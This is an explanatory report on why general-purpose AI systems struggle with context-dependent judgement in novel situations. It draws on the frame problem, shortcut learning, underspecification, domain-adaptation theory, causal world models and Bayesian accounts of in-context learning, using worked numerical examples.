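# Context-dependent judgement in novel situations: why general-purpose AI systems struggle with it and how to test for it

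## What does it mean to judge which context applies?

Context-dependent judgement is the ability to work out what kind of situation one is in, and so which rule, goal or standard applies. People do this all day, mostly without noticing. For example, "clear the table" in a restaurant, once the guests have left, means taking the plates away and throwing out the leftovers. In a watchmaker's workshop, where forty small parts lie in the order they came out of the watch, a helper given the same request should move the parts onto a tray without disturbing that order, or ask first. A helper who knows only the restaurant's rule will do damage in the workshop.

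Critics of present-day AI argue that systems which learn from data do well on tasks like those they learned from, but are prone to apply familiar rules in situations where those rules do not belong. How far this is true, and whether it is becoming less true, are mostly empirical questions, but answering them requires defining some terms first.

### The terms

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies the term "general-purpose AI" to models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Here, the term means a system that people use for many kinds of task and that nobody built for just one. Such a system usually has a large language model at its core, a neural network that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. A narrow system is one whose developers trained it for one task or a small family of tasks, such as recognising road signs. Its developers can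 often settle the context in advance, since they know, for example, that a road-sign recogniser will be in a car facing a road. A general-purpose system may get the request "clear the table" from a restaurant manager, a watchmaker or a database administrator, for whom a table is a set of records and clearing it means deleting them.

Context here means the facts about a situation that determine which rule, goal or standard applies in it. This is narrower than everyday usage, which would include the colour of the restaurant's walls even though it does not affect which rule applies to the plates. It is also wider than what people mention, because the decisive fact often goes unstated. Context inference means working out from the available evidence which context one is in. People do this even when naming things. In *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues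 (2024) describe the linguist William Labov's finding that people may call a cup a bowl when soup is involved and a vase when flowers are.

A system's training distribution is the range of cases it learned from and how often each kind occurred. A case is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different range or mix of cases, so it can be OOD even if everything in it is familiar. For example, a helper might learn from 10,000 restaurant tables, on 100 of which a guest has forgotten something of value. Throwing away whatever is left is the right habit for 99 per cent of those tables. In a clubhouse where members leave their belongings on the tables during meetings, the same habit is wrong almost every time, even though the helper has seen all the objects before. The helper learned a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the right answer in training but isn't the reason the answer is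 right. Here the cue was that something had been left on the table.

### Four steps

Judging which context applies can go wrong in several places, so this report splits it into four steps. The split is the report's own way of sorting evidence, and a real system does not have to go through the steps one by one.

The helper must first infer the context, by noticing the tweezers, the eyeglass and the neat rows and concluding that this is a workshop. The helper must then choose the rule that fits, which here is to preserve the order of the parts. Someone can get the first step right and the second wrong, by recognising the workshop but sweeping the table anyway. The third step is to notice when no known context fits. Suppose half the restaurant's guests have fallen ill, and the waiter has never seen this happen. The room is still a restaurant and the food is still leftovers, but a waiter who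 followed the usual rule would throw away food that could show a doctor what made the guests ill. The last step is to adapt, either by reasoning from what the rules are for, and so keeping the food covered and cold, or by finding somebody who knows what to do.

Failures at different steps can look identical. The helper may throw watch parts in the bin after failing to recognise the workshop, or after recognising it and picking the wrong rule. More information would help only in the first case.

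### The argument

Critics put the case in many ways. Stated as premises and a conclusion, it runs roughly as follows.

1. The right response to many requests depends on the context. (Conceptual. The table is enough to show it.)
2. Learned systems are reliable on cases that resemble their training distribution, and less reliable the further a case lies from it. (Empirical, with some theory behind it.)
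3. General-purpose systems in ordinary use keep meeting cases outside their training distribution. (Empirical.)
4. In such cases they often misread the context, or fail to notice that no familiar context fits, and apply a familiar rule anyway. (Empirical.)
5. Further training on the failures found so far repairs those failures and leaves the general tendency in place. (Empirical, and the most disputed.)

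Conclusion: general-purpose AI systems will go on making errors of context in novel situations, however well they score on familiar ones.

The first four premises support a conclusion about today's systems. Only the fifth supports the words "will go on", and it is hard to test because whenever one failure is fixed, a critic can point to another. The third premise weakens as training data grow, since a system that has learned from a large share of what people have written finds fewer situations new. It still has some force because familiar things can combine in unfamiliar ways. The word "often" in the fourth premise means little without a count and a comparison with people, who also throw away things they should have kept.

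People who say that AI systems struggle to judge context may be making any of three claims. The first is that no system that learns from data the way current ones do could ever judge context as people do. A failure by this year's model is very weak evidence for that, and a single such system that judged context reliably would refute it. The second is that current training causes the weakness, by rewarding the wrong things or leaving out the right ones. If so, some change in training method should remove a whole class of failures at once. The third is that the weakness is real but already shrinking. Checking this requires giving successive systems new tests of the same kind, such as ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. The second and third claims can both be true. The first is compatible with improvement only if the improvement stops short of human judgement,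 and its defenders should say where they expect it to stop.

### Where the argument comes from

The oldest strand is the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes posed in 1969 as a difficulty in logic. *The Frame Problem*, Murray Shanahan's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates it with two rules: painting an object gives it a new colour, and moving an object gives it a new position. A program paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. Strict logic permits the conclusion that the object is in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. One fix is to add a rule for each property that an action leaves unchanged. This takes almost one rule for every pairing of an action with a property, so 100 actions and 1,000 properties would need nearly 100,000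 extra rules. Logicians eventually found compact ways to state the default that things stay as they are unless there is evidence of change, and Shanahan judges the technical problem "more-or-less solved".

Philosophers had meanwhile seen a larger problem behind it, which was how to know which facts are relevant in the first place. In Shanahan's example, a robot takes a teacup out of a cupboard. The relevant fact is that the cup is now ready to fill if the robot is making tea, or that part of the shelf is now bare if it is cleaning the cupboard. Relevance therefore depends on context, but the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected that a program can recognise a context only by features it has already picked out as relevant within some broader context, and so on without end. *Cognition in Context* (Wheeler, 2008) accordingly defines the frame problem as explaining how systems manage to be "adaptively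 sensitive to context-dependent relevance".

The best-known version of this difficulty comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) describes three imaginary robots. The first must rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The battery and the bomb are on the same wagon, so when the robot pulls the wagon out, the bomb comes too. The robot knew the bomb was on the wagon but did not infer that it would move with the battery. The second robot tries to deduce every consequence of its plan. It has just proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and has started on a proof about how often the wheels will turn, when the bomb goes off. The third sorts consequences into relevant and irrelevant, and is still listing the irrelevant ones when the bomb explodes. Dennett concludes that the designers need a system that "genuinely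 ignores most of what it knows" without first examining it all. He adds that perfect knowledge would not help, because a robot could assign the right probability to every effect of every action and still fail to find the one that matters in time.

That last point still holds, since language models clearly know a great deal. The setting fits them less well, because these robots keep their beliefs as a list of explicit sentences and run out of time going through it, and a language model has no such list. It is more like the first robot, which had the fact but did not use it. *ProRAC* (2025), a study of how language models reason about actions, found that they lose track of the state of objects, overlook indirect effects and disregard an action's stated preconditions. It linked these errors to the frame problem and two related problems in classical AI. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning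 Quality* (2026) describes the car-wash question, which never mentions the car's location, as a modern example of the frame problem.

There is limited evidence that some models can judge which context applies. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (Oka, 2025) gave 13 models a list of ten things going on in a city, from mimosa in bloom to an apartment building close to collapse, and asked which of them mattered for a walk to the library. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6 points out of 60, and the other three commercial models averaged between 41 and 47. Several small open models scored close to zero. But the test used only one scenario with five trials per model, and GPT-4o, one of the models tested, graded the answers. The prompt also asked outright which information the model could ignore, while a good part of the skill is thinking to ask that question unprompted,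 as one would have to in the bomb room.

Peter Denning and John Arquilla's column *The Context Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, in Communications of the ACM, moved the problem from thought experiments to deployed systems. Their main example is the American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021. An algorithm that looked for suspicious patterns of movement flagged a car on its way to the airport, a human operator approved the strike, and it killed a family trying to leave. According to news reports, the operator had felt a doubt, which the algorithm could not register. Denning and Arquilla trace such failures to background knowledge so obvious to people that nobody states it, and they find it hard to see how a machine could ever master it. The column asserts this limit in principle more than it argues for it.

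Two of the column's supporting claims are out of date. The first is that a trained network's rules are fixed, so it cannot adapt to a new situation without retraining. A language model's weights do stay fixed while people use it, but it can still pick up a task from examples or instructions in the prompt (in-context learning). The second is that neural networks are unlikely to perform at the level of human experts. By 2025 leading systems had exceeded PhD-level experts on science benchmarks, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release that also called their performance "jagged", with failures on some seemingly simple tasks. The column's practical advice is still sound, which is to test a system under the conditions in which it will operate and not to assume that success in one context carries over to another.

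Some researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to act as people intend, apply this argument to values. A system that wrongly extends a belief about the world will eventually make a bad prediction, which its developers can correct. But if it wrongly extends a value to a case no human has ever faced, there may be no observation that exposes the error. These researchers think language models are already good at weighing concepts against each other once somebody has supplied the right ones, but weak at noticing when a description leaves out the thing that matters. When Plato defined man as a featherless biped, the story goes, Diogenes held up a plucked chicken. Everyone present could see it was a chicken, but someone who had only read a description of it as a small, pale fellow might well take it for a man.

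The onlookers in the example could see the chicken, but the reader has only a few words to go on. Some apparent failures of judgement are due to a lack of evidence, and the right response in those cases is to ask for more. The broader claim that language models pass benchmarks without generalising at all is weaker, because its defenders attribute every new success to a pattern found in the data. Unless they name in advance a test that would change their minds if a model passed it, no result can count against the claim.

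Ilievski and colleagues make the most careful comparison of human and machine generalisation, and they mostly criticise present methods. They write that people generalise from a few examples and cope with shifted conditions because they bring strong common-sense expectations, often causal ones, to a new case, whereas statistical learning works from correlations. Their scorecard gives statistical learning a plus for accuracy and for handling large and complex data, and a minus for learning from few examples, for robustness to out-of-distribution data and for combining known parts in new ways. It allows no partial credit, so learning from few examples gets a minus even though the same paper describes language models' in-context learning, a form of it, as remarkable.

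Ilievski and colleagues' theoretical point does not depend on the scorecard. The main mathematical theories of learning assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the training cases, and where that assumption fails there are, in general, no guarantees. This does not establish premise 2, since a system without a guarantee may still do well, but it means that good results on familiar cases cannot by themselves show how a system will do on novel ones. Ilievski and colleagues also leave open how a person or machine can tell when a context is too novel for an old generalisation to apply.

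## Why can success on familiar data fail to carry over to unfamiliar situations?

Training a model means adjusting it until its average error is low over a collection of examples, so each kind of case counts in proportion to how often it appears. The restaurant helper who throws away whatever is left on a table makes a mistake at 1 table in 100. Learning to spot forgotten valuables can therefore lower the average error by at most one percentage point, however much the valuables are worth. Developers can give extra weight to serious mistakes, but only to those they have thought of.

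Developers then check the model on examples they kept back from training. These usually come from a random split of the same collection, so they contain the same kinds of case in the same proportions. A good score is evidence that the model has done more than memorise. But developers can't tell from the score which of two rules the model has learned if the rules agree on nearly all of those cases and disagree elsewhere.

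### Many rules fit the same data

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could produce many different models that perform equally well on held-out data. One of their examples is the standard epidemic model, in which early growth depends only on the rate at which infected people infect others minus the rate at which they recover. Suppose that difference is 0.2 a day. A transmission rate of 0.3 fits if people stay infectious for ten days (0.3 − 0.1), and a rate of 0.7 fits if they stay infectious for two (0.7 − 0.5). The two versions give the same case counts early on, but infections later peak at 30 per cent of the population in the first version and under 5 per cent in the second.

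The same thing happens in image recognition. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and changed only the random seed, which fixes arbitrary choices such as the starting weights. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated photographs, they averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary photographs barely predicted its score on pixelated ones.

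Underspecification explains that spread, but not most of the drop. On ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied settings and positions, the 50 copies averaged 26 per cent with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points, so their low scores were not due to an unlucky random seed.

In the early language model BERT, chance affected a more worrying habit, the association of professions with gender. D'Amour and colleagues made 100 versions that rated how similar two sentences are, and all of them matched human ratings about equally well (correlations of 0.87 to 0.90). But the correlation between each version's gender associations for professions and American employment statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. These are small, old models, and repeating the experiment on a current one would mean training it dozens of times.

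Any learner must prefer some rules over others. Ilievski and colleagues note that, without prior knowledge, no learner generalises better than any other on average across all possible distributions. The practical question is which rules a learner tends to settle on.

### Shortcuts

An AI system often learns to rely on whatever feature is easiest to pick up from its training data. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller, so the network could have used shape, position or size to tell them apart. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when the link between shape and position was broken,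 because it had learned to use position. A convolutional network, whose design makes position hard to use, would not have taken this shortcut.

Real data contain subtler cues. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia well in X-rays from the hospitals it had learned from, but surprisingly badly in X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more cases than others. Animals also use unintended cues, as when rats that seemed to distinguish the colours of a maze's walls were found to be distinguishing the paints by smell.

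Such networks can generalise very broadly, even labelling an abstract pattern a guitar with high confidence. Geirhos and colleagues describe the problem as a failure "to generalise in the intended direction". This fits the critics' complaint about context, which is also about applying a familiar rule too widely.

### Cows and camels

Geirhos and colleagues also mention networks that recognise cows on grass but not on a beach. To see how training can produce this, suppose an image collection has equal numbers of cows and camels, with 95 per cent of the cows on grass and 95 per cent of the camels on sand. A rule that uses only the background scores 95 per cent. A rule that uses only the animal's shape scores 90 per cent, because some animals are far away or half hidden. If training selects whichever rule scores higher, it selects the background rule. If the pairing is then reversed, so that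 95 per cent of the cows stand on sand and 95 per cent of the camels on grass, the background rule scores 5 per cent and the shape rule still scores 90.

Seeing both cues does not necessarily help a model do better. If the shape rule's mistakes have nothing to do with the background, the two rules disagree on 14 per cent of the training photographs, with the background right on 9.5 per cent and shape right on the other 4.5. The most accurate way to combine the two answers is therefore to follow the background every time and ignore shape. A real model would probably do somewhat better than this, because it has more to go on than two yes-or-no answers and could trust an unusually clear outline.

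This problem differs from underspecification, where several rules do equally well in training, as with the stars and moons. Here the shortcut does better in training than the other rules, so 50 retrainings would give 50 models that rely on the grass. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. Their medical example is a network that diagnosed skin lesions using ink marks, which doctors had drawn around the lesions they already thought were cancerous.

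When rules tie on the ordinary test, a developer can put the candidate models through a harder test and keep one that passes, without losing ordinary accuracy. In the cow case, however, the better rule scores five points lower on the ordinary test, so a developer who goes by that test will reject it.

### What theory guarantees

There is a mathematical limit on how badly things can go. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound for rules that sort cases into two classes. Leaving out a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the samples grow, it is:

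error in the new setting ≤ error in the training setting + distance + λ

Two rules the learner could have chosen may disagree at different rates in the training setting and the new one. The distance is the largest such difference over all pairs of rules, and it has little to do with how different the settings look. Developers can estimate it without knowing any right answers in the new setting. The last term, λ (lambda), is the lowest total error any single rule can achieve when its errors in the two settings are added together. If λ is large, no available rule works well in both settings, and training data alone is unlikely to lead to a good rule for the new one.

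Suppose the learner can choose only between the background rule and the shape rule. The two rules disagree on 14 per cent of the training photographs and 86 per cent of the reversed ones, so the distance is 72 points. The shape rule has the lowest combined error, with 10 per cent in each setting, so λ is 20 points.

| Rule | Training error | Distance | λ | Upper limit on new error | Actual new error |
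|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 5% | 72% | 20% | 97% | 95% |
| Shape | 10% | 72% | 20% | 102% | 10% |

The bound is almost exact for the background rule, but for the shape rule, which is the better rule, it exceeds 100 per cent and is therefore useless. The bound gives only a maximum error, so a large distance does not imply that a model will fail. The critics' second premise, that reliability falls with unfamiliarity, therefore still needs experimental evidence. The bound is also hard to apply, because nobody can calculate λ without correct answers from the new setting. In addition, a large neural network can express so many rules that some pair will disagree far more in one setting than in the other, which raises the bound and makes it less useful.

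λ does help to make the problem of context precise. If a rule can read only the words "clear the table", no single rule does well in both the restaurant and the workshop, and λ is large. If the rule can also take in the tweezers and the rows of small parts, one rule can do well in both. More restaurant data would not help the first rule at all, whereas a look around the room might.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that, in general, even a cleverer learner cannot do without any one of these terms if it gets no right answers from the new setting. One of their constructions can be pictured as a street where a learner sees only the odd-numbered houses, none of which has a dog, and must then predict for the even-numbered houses, all of which have one. The only rules available have the form "every house below number N has a dog". Such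 rules can barely distinguish the odd houses from the even ones, so the distance is close to zero. The correct answer for each house also stays the same. Yet the rule that is perfect on the odd houses is wrong about every even one, because λ is close to its maximum.

The street example is a worst case, but according to the same paper, adaptation clearly works in practice for both animals and machines. The theorems show that similarity alone cannot guarantee that it will work.

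### Varied training and causal models

A developer who suspects a shortcut can look for data in which it stops working. Suppose the photographs come from two countries, and the background predicts the animal 99 per cent of the time in one and 85 per cent in the other. Averaged over both, the background rule scores 92 per cent, still higher than the shape rule's 90. But the background rule's score drops by 14 points between countries while the shape rule's stays the same, which suggests that the background is the shortcut. Several training methods therefore favour cues whose link to the answer is stable across environments. Geirhos and colleagues report that in robotics, varying the colours, textures and lighting of a simulated world helps a lot when the robot moves to the real one.

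These methods need to know which environment each example came from, as Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*. The steady cue must also stay steady in the new setting. If the cows stand on grass equally often in both countries, comparing the countries does not reveal that grass is an unreliable cue. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) warns that naively forcing a large pretrained image model to ignore its surroundings could make it forget useful features. It instead trains the model to be more aware of the domain while keeping that knowledge separate from its decision about the object. This seems the better approach for judging context, since a helper needs to know whether it is in a workshop or a restaurant to be useful there.

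In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent that makes near-optimal decisions under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model, meaning a model of what affects what in that environment and how strongly. The result holds regardless of the agent's design or training.

An example with a lamp illustrates the idea behind the proof. An agent earns a point for guessing correctly whether the lamp is on. Left alone, the lamp is on 30 per cent of the time, so the agent should guess "off". If the agent is told that somebody will force the lamp on with a certain probability, its best guess changes to "on" when that probability reaches 2/7, because the lamp's overall chance of being on is then one half. An observer who knew nothing about the lamp could calculate the 30 per cent from the point at which the guess changes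 as the probability rises. An agent that changes its guess at the right point must therefore encode that figure in some form.

Richens and Everitt show that the same method, applied to everything that influences the outcome, recovers nearly all such causal structures, including parts the agent never observes. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best possible ones, the recovered model is slightly off. They also prove a converse result, that a good enough causal model is sufficient to find good decisions under such changes.

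The assumptions are hard to meet because the "large enough set" consists of every mixture of local changes to every relevant variable, and no test of a real system comes close to covering that. A model that still performs well under three kinds of shift may have learned part of the causal structure, as Richens and Everitt expect, or perhaps a shortcut that holds under all three.

The proof also assumes that the agent knows what has changed. In Richens and Everitt's example, a doctor moves to a ward and knows that all its patients have received a certain treatment. They argue that known changes are the easier case, so any knowledge an agent needs for known changes it also needs for unknown ones. That is correct, but the result does not cover how an agent infers which context it is in. The helper in the workshop is not told that the rules have changed, and a perfect causal model of watches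 and restaurants would not by itself be enough for the helper to work out whether it is in a workshop or a restaurant.

Two further assumptions limit where the theorem applies. The first is that the agent's decision does not affect the environment it is judged on, which fits classification but not a helper who moves the parts. Richens and Everitt expected that this assumption could be relaxed, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper whose title claims the result "even under mediation", meaning even when decisions do affect the environment. The second is that the goal stays fixed while the environment changes, whereas going from restaurant to workshop changes both. The converse result partly helps here, because an agent with the right causal model can use it for any goal that depends on the same variables, provided somebody tells it the goal.

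Both sides of the dispute can use this theorem. Critics can point out that even unlimited examples of two linked variables generally do not show which causes the other, unless the learner makes further assumptions. Optimists can reply that training across many environments rewards a system for learning causes, and that general-purpose systems get more varied training than any earlier systems. Richens and Everitt cite an encouraging case, a small language model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model formed an internal representation of the board, and when researchers edited that representation, even into positions outside its training data, its predictions changed to match.

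### What is unfamiliar to a model trained on the internet?

All of this assumes that we know the training distribution. This was easy for classifiers trained on ImageNet, which consists almost entirely of photographs, so sketches were a fair test of unfamiliar material. CLIP, a later image model, learned from captioned images across the web. It did far better on sketches than the ImageNet classifiers, and many researchers took this as evidence that it could generalise to new domains.

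Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, tested that belief by training CLIP from scratch on 57 million natural images, with drawings, paintings and other renditions filtered out. They trained a second version on 57 million images taken at random from the same web collection. The two versions scored about the same on natural images, 37 and 38 per cent, but on renditions the first scored 22 per cent and the second 41 per cent. Replacing 13 million of the first version's natural images with renditions raised its score on renditions to 40 per cent. The relative gap was much the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so more natural images alone did not close it.

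Much of the apparent generalisation therefore came from renditions already in the training data. This supports the critics, though the distinction doesn't matter to a user who wants sketches recognised. However, models that had learned from more natural images needed fewer renditions to reach a given score, so broad experience made the new domain easier to learn. That bears on the critics' fifth premise, that repairs leave the general tendency in place. Here the repair took fairly little data, but the experiment did not test whether it would help with the next unfamiliar style.

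Few groups can filter and retrain a large language model in this way, and the training data are often secret, so researchers have tried other methods. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes a small language model trained from scratch on simple machine-written stories without spelling mistakes, then given text with added typos, which were certain to be new to it. This gives excellent control over what is new to the model, but typos appear millions of times in the training data of any commercial model.

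*OODBench* (2026) instead estimates the overlap between its unusual images and the training data of open models, putting it at no more than 5 per cent for at least nine in ten of them. For closed models it has to argue indirectly, partly from that figure.

Some papers use "out-of-distribution" very loosely. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), the term covers a multiple-choice question with an extra, distracting option and a passage of 128 words where the earlier ones had 10 to 64. Such changes may well cause a model to make mistakes, but they are very different from a situation nobody has met before. According to *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, language models can get worse abruptly when they move to another language or to highly specialised jargon. However, the benchmark it cites for large pretrained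 models compares accuracy inside and outside a single training domain, and a model trained on much of the web may have seen plenty of data from both.

Wang and colleagues offer the most useful correction to the concept, which is to ask whether an input is unlikely relative to a particular stage of training. A modern model is trained first on a vast body of text, then on examples of instructions with good responses, then on feedback about which responses people prefer, and each stage has its own distribution. A coding request in an odd format may be common in the first stage's data but rare in the second's. If the model then fails, it probably has the knowledge but didn't follow the instruction, which calls for a different remedy than missing knowledge would.

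Their definition still requires someone to specify what "unlikely" means, and they concede that outsiders can often observe the early stages only in part or not at all. A deeper difficulty is that whether an input counts as novel depends on which of its features are compared. Almost any paragraph of new text is so unlikely that it has never occurred before, yet nearly all its words and topics are common. Wang and colleagues allow for one version of this, in which several shifts occur together, as when a doctor asks about a new drug for an unfamiliar group of patients.

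For large models, "out-of-distribution" has a clear meaning when the speaker names the stage of training and the feature that has changed, but the term means very little without those details. It is also less central to the critics' case than they tend to assume. A model may have read thousands of accounts of both restaurants and clubhouses and still clear the members' belongings off the clubhouse tables, because most requests to clear a table come from restaurants. It would have misjudged the context even though nothing in it was unfamiliar. But a model that has read that much also has the knowledge to get the answer right, provided that something in the request or the room leads it to the clubhouse rule.

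## How do language models infer what task they face, and what happens when the task is new?

A language model can often work out which task it faces from a few examples in the prompt. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) describes a prompt with the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by the unfinished line "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave the highest probability to "Polish". Its developers had trained it only to predict the next word, and lists like this are rare in ordinary text, so it was unclear where the ability came from.

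Xie and colleagues start their explanation with ordinary documents. A short biography tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model predicts the next word better if it can identify the text as a biography, so training reinforces that skill. The prompt about Einstein and Gandhi looks like a string of fragments from biographies, and the model uses the same skill to identify the pattern of a name followed by a nationality.

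### Tasks as hypotheses

On this account, in-context learning is mostly recognition. The model treats each task it met in training as a hypothesis about the prompt, and weighs the hypotheses by Bayes' rule:

P(task | prompt) = P(prompt | task) × P(task) ÷ P(prompt)

P(task), the prior, is how common the task was in training. P(prompt | task), the likelihood, is how probable this prompt would be if that were the task. P(prompt) is the sum of prior times likelihood over all tasks, and dividing by it makes the results, called posteriors, add up to 1. The model's prediction is an average of the predictions it would make for each task, weighted by the posteriors.

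Xie and colleagues proved that this leads to the best possible predictions as examples accumulate, at least for artificial documents generated by simple random processes. One condition is that each example must carry more information about the task than the unnatural transitions between examples remove, such as "German" followed by "Mahatma Gandhi", which hardly ever occurs in a real biography. Small networks trained on such artificial documents learned from examples in the prompt. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2026) showed for a simplified network that uncertainty about which type of task applies shrinks exponentially with the number of examples.

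Both results assume that the model is given a kind of task that appeared in its training. The critics' argument is about new kinds of task.

Suppose a model has learned only two tasks, translating English words into French (prior 0.8) and giving their opposites (prior 0.2). The prompt reads "cat: tahc, dog: neihc, bread:". The answers are French words spelled backwards, so the right continuation is "niap". Neither learned task makes the prompt likely. Say its likelihood is 0.001 under translation, since the letters belong to the right French words, and 0.0001 under opposites. Prior times likelihood is 0.0008 for translation and 0.00002 for opposites. The model therefore gives translation a posterior of 0.0008 ÷ 0.00082, or about 0.98, and answers "pain".

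The posterior of 0.98 measures how much better translation fits than opposites do. Both fit badly, as the low total of 0.00082 showed, but dividing by that total removed the evidence. More examples make the problem worse. If two more backward words have the same likelihoods as the first two, the posterior for translation rises to 0.998.

One remedy is to reserve some probability for a task that is new to the model. Suppose this "unknown task" has a prior of 0.01 and gives the original prompt a likelihood of 0.2. Multiplying the other priors by 0.99 keeps the total at 1.

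| Task | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 0.792 | 0.001 | 0.000792 | 0.28 |
| Opposites | 0.198 | 0.0001 | 0.0000198 | 0.01 |
| Unknown | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.71 |

The unknown task is now the most probable, even though its prior was only 1 per cent. But the likelihood of 0.2 is unrealistically high. "Something else" has to cover every possible task, including ones that pair "cat" with "7" or "purple", so its probability is spread over a vast number of prompts and each gets very little. With a likelihood of 0.0001, the unknown task would have a posterior of about 0.1 per cent. It needs a likelihood of about 0.08 to reach one half. A system that handles new tasks well must therefore have some idea of what new tasks tend to look like, for example that they are often variations on old ones. Even a system that correctly concludes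 that the task is unknown still has to work out what to write after "bread".

### Do real models follow Bayes' rule?

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when updating their beliefs as evidence arrives in the prompt, although models with suitable tools could already make complex updates. *Position* (2026), a paper on how to coordinate AI agents, reports that tests in 2024 found models' predictions break conditions that a Bayesian's predictions should meet when the order of the data carries no information. The same paper notes that the correct Bayesian answer is often unclear for a model trained on the web, because nobody can list the tasks or their prior probabilities.

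There is some evidence that language models process prompts in a way that resembles Bayesian inference. In earlier work, small networks trained on problems with known posteriors learned to compute them. *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025) followed this up in larger language models. It found that their internal states moved smoothly as the prompt supplied more evidence, and that the position of these states correlated strongly with how uncertain a Bayesian reasoner would be. The paper does not claim that these models compute true posteriors for natural language.

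Some departures from Bayes' rule help a model, because a perfect Bayesian can never infer a task that is missing from its initial list of possible tasks.

### Going beyond the training tasks

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, tested this with small transformers, the type of network that language models use. Each task was a rule that multiplied ten input numbers by ten fixed weights and added up the results. The model saw up to 50 sets of input numbers, with the output for every set but the last, and had to predict the missing output. The ten weights can be pictured as an arrow from the centre of a ten-dimensional sphere to its surface. In training, every arrow lay within a certain angle of the north pole. The tests used arrows pointing in all directions, including towards the south pole, where the weights are those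 at the north pole with their signs reversed.

The researchers trained 12 models, with training ranges from 15° to 180°. Models with a range below about 120° did well on new rules inside their range and worse outside it. Above about 120°, models did about equally well everywhere, even near the south pole, where they had never seen a rule. The threshold rose to about 135° when the outputs were noisy or when the model had to sort inputs into two classes. Adding layers did not change the threshold.

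In ten dimensions, a range of 120° contains about 94 per cent of all possible rules, so only about 6 per cent fell outside these models' training range. However, the threshold was about the same in three dimensions, where that range contains only 75 per cent.

A perfect Bayesian predictor would have failed near the south pole, because its prior gives no probability to rules outside the training range. However many examples it is given, it can at best settle on the nearest rule inside that range. It is optimal only for tasks from the training distribution, and the transformers beat it elsewhere because they had not learned to match it exactly. Above the threshold, they behaved much like ordinary least squares, a standard method for fitting weights to data that doesn't assume some weights are likelier than others. Within their training range, the narrowly trained models needed fewer examples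 than least squares, because training had already narrowed down the likely weights.

The number of training rules mattered as well as their variety. Goddard and colleagues trained 480 more models on between 4 and 2,048 distinct rules. Models trained on too few rules memorised them and failed on new ones, even within the range covered in training. Models trained on many similar rules succeeded only on new rules of the same sort. The models that succeeded both inside and outside the training range had trained on many varied rules.

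All of these rules, old and new, were weighted sums, so a model that had learned to fit weighted sums could fit the new ones too. Goddard and colleagues cite other experiments in which transformers largely failed when the inputs changed or when the kind of relation between input and output did. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, interpret this study and two others as showing that in-context learning extends to new tasks only to a limited degree. Their own results suggest that training mixes in which extreme tasks are more common help a model pick the right task when conditions change, but make it generalise worse when training data are scarce.

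### Retrieving a task and learning one

*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) looks inside small transformers to see how they handle familiar and new tasks. In one experiment, each sequence is a series of rolls of one loaded die, and the model must predict the next roll. Suppose a model knows three dice, on which six comes up 10, 30 and 50 per cent of the time. It can retrieve, by working out which known die best explains the rolls so far, or it can learn, by counting how often each number has come up. If six comes up 90 per cent of the time on a new die, a model that retrieves will never give six a probability above 50 per cent, while a model that counts will get close to 90.

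Yan and colleagues found both methods in the same network. For familiar dice, the network's internal state was roughly a weighted average of a few directions, one for each die, and the weights closely tracked the Bayesian posterior. Overwriting these weights shifted the predictions towards the corresponding mixture of dice. For new dice, the network relied on a different set of directions, nearly at right angles to the first. Suppressing the directions for familiar dice removed all that the network had gained from earlier rolls of those dice, but only 12 per cent of its gain on new dice. Suppressing the other set removed 96 per cent of the gain on new dice and 4 per cent of the gain on familiar ones.

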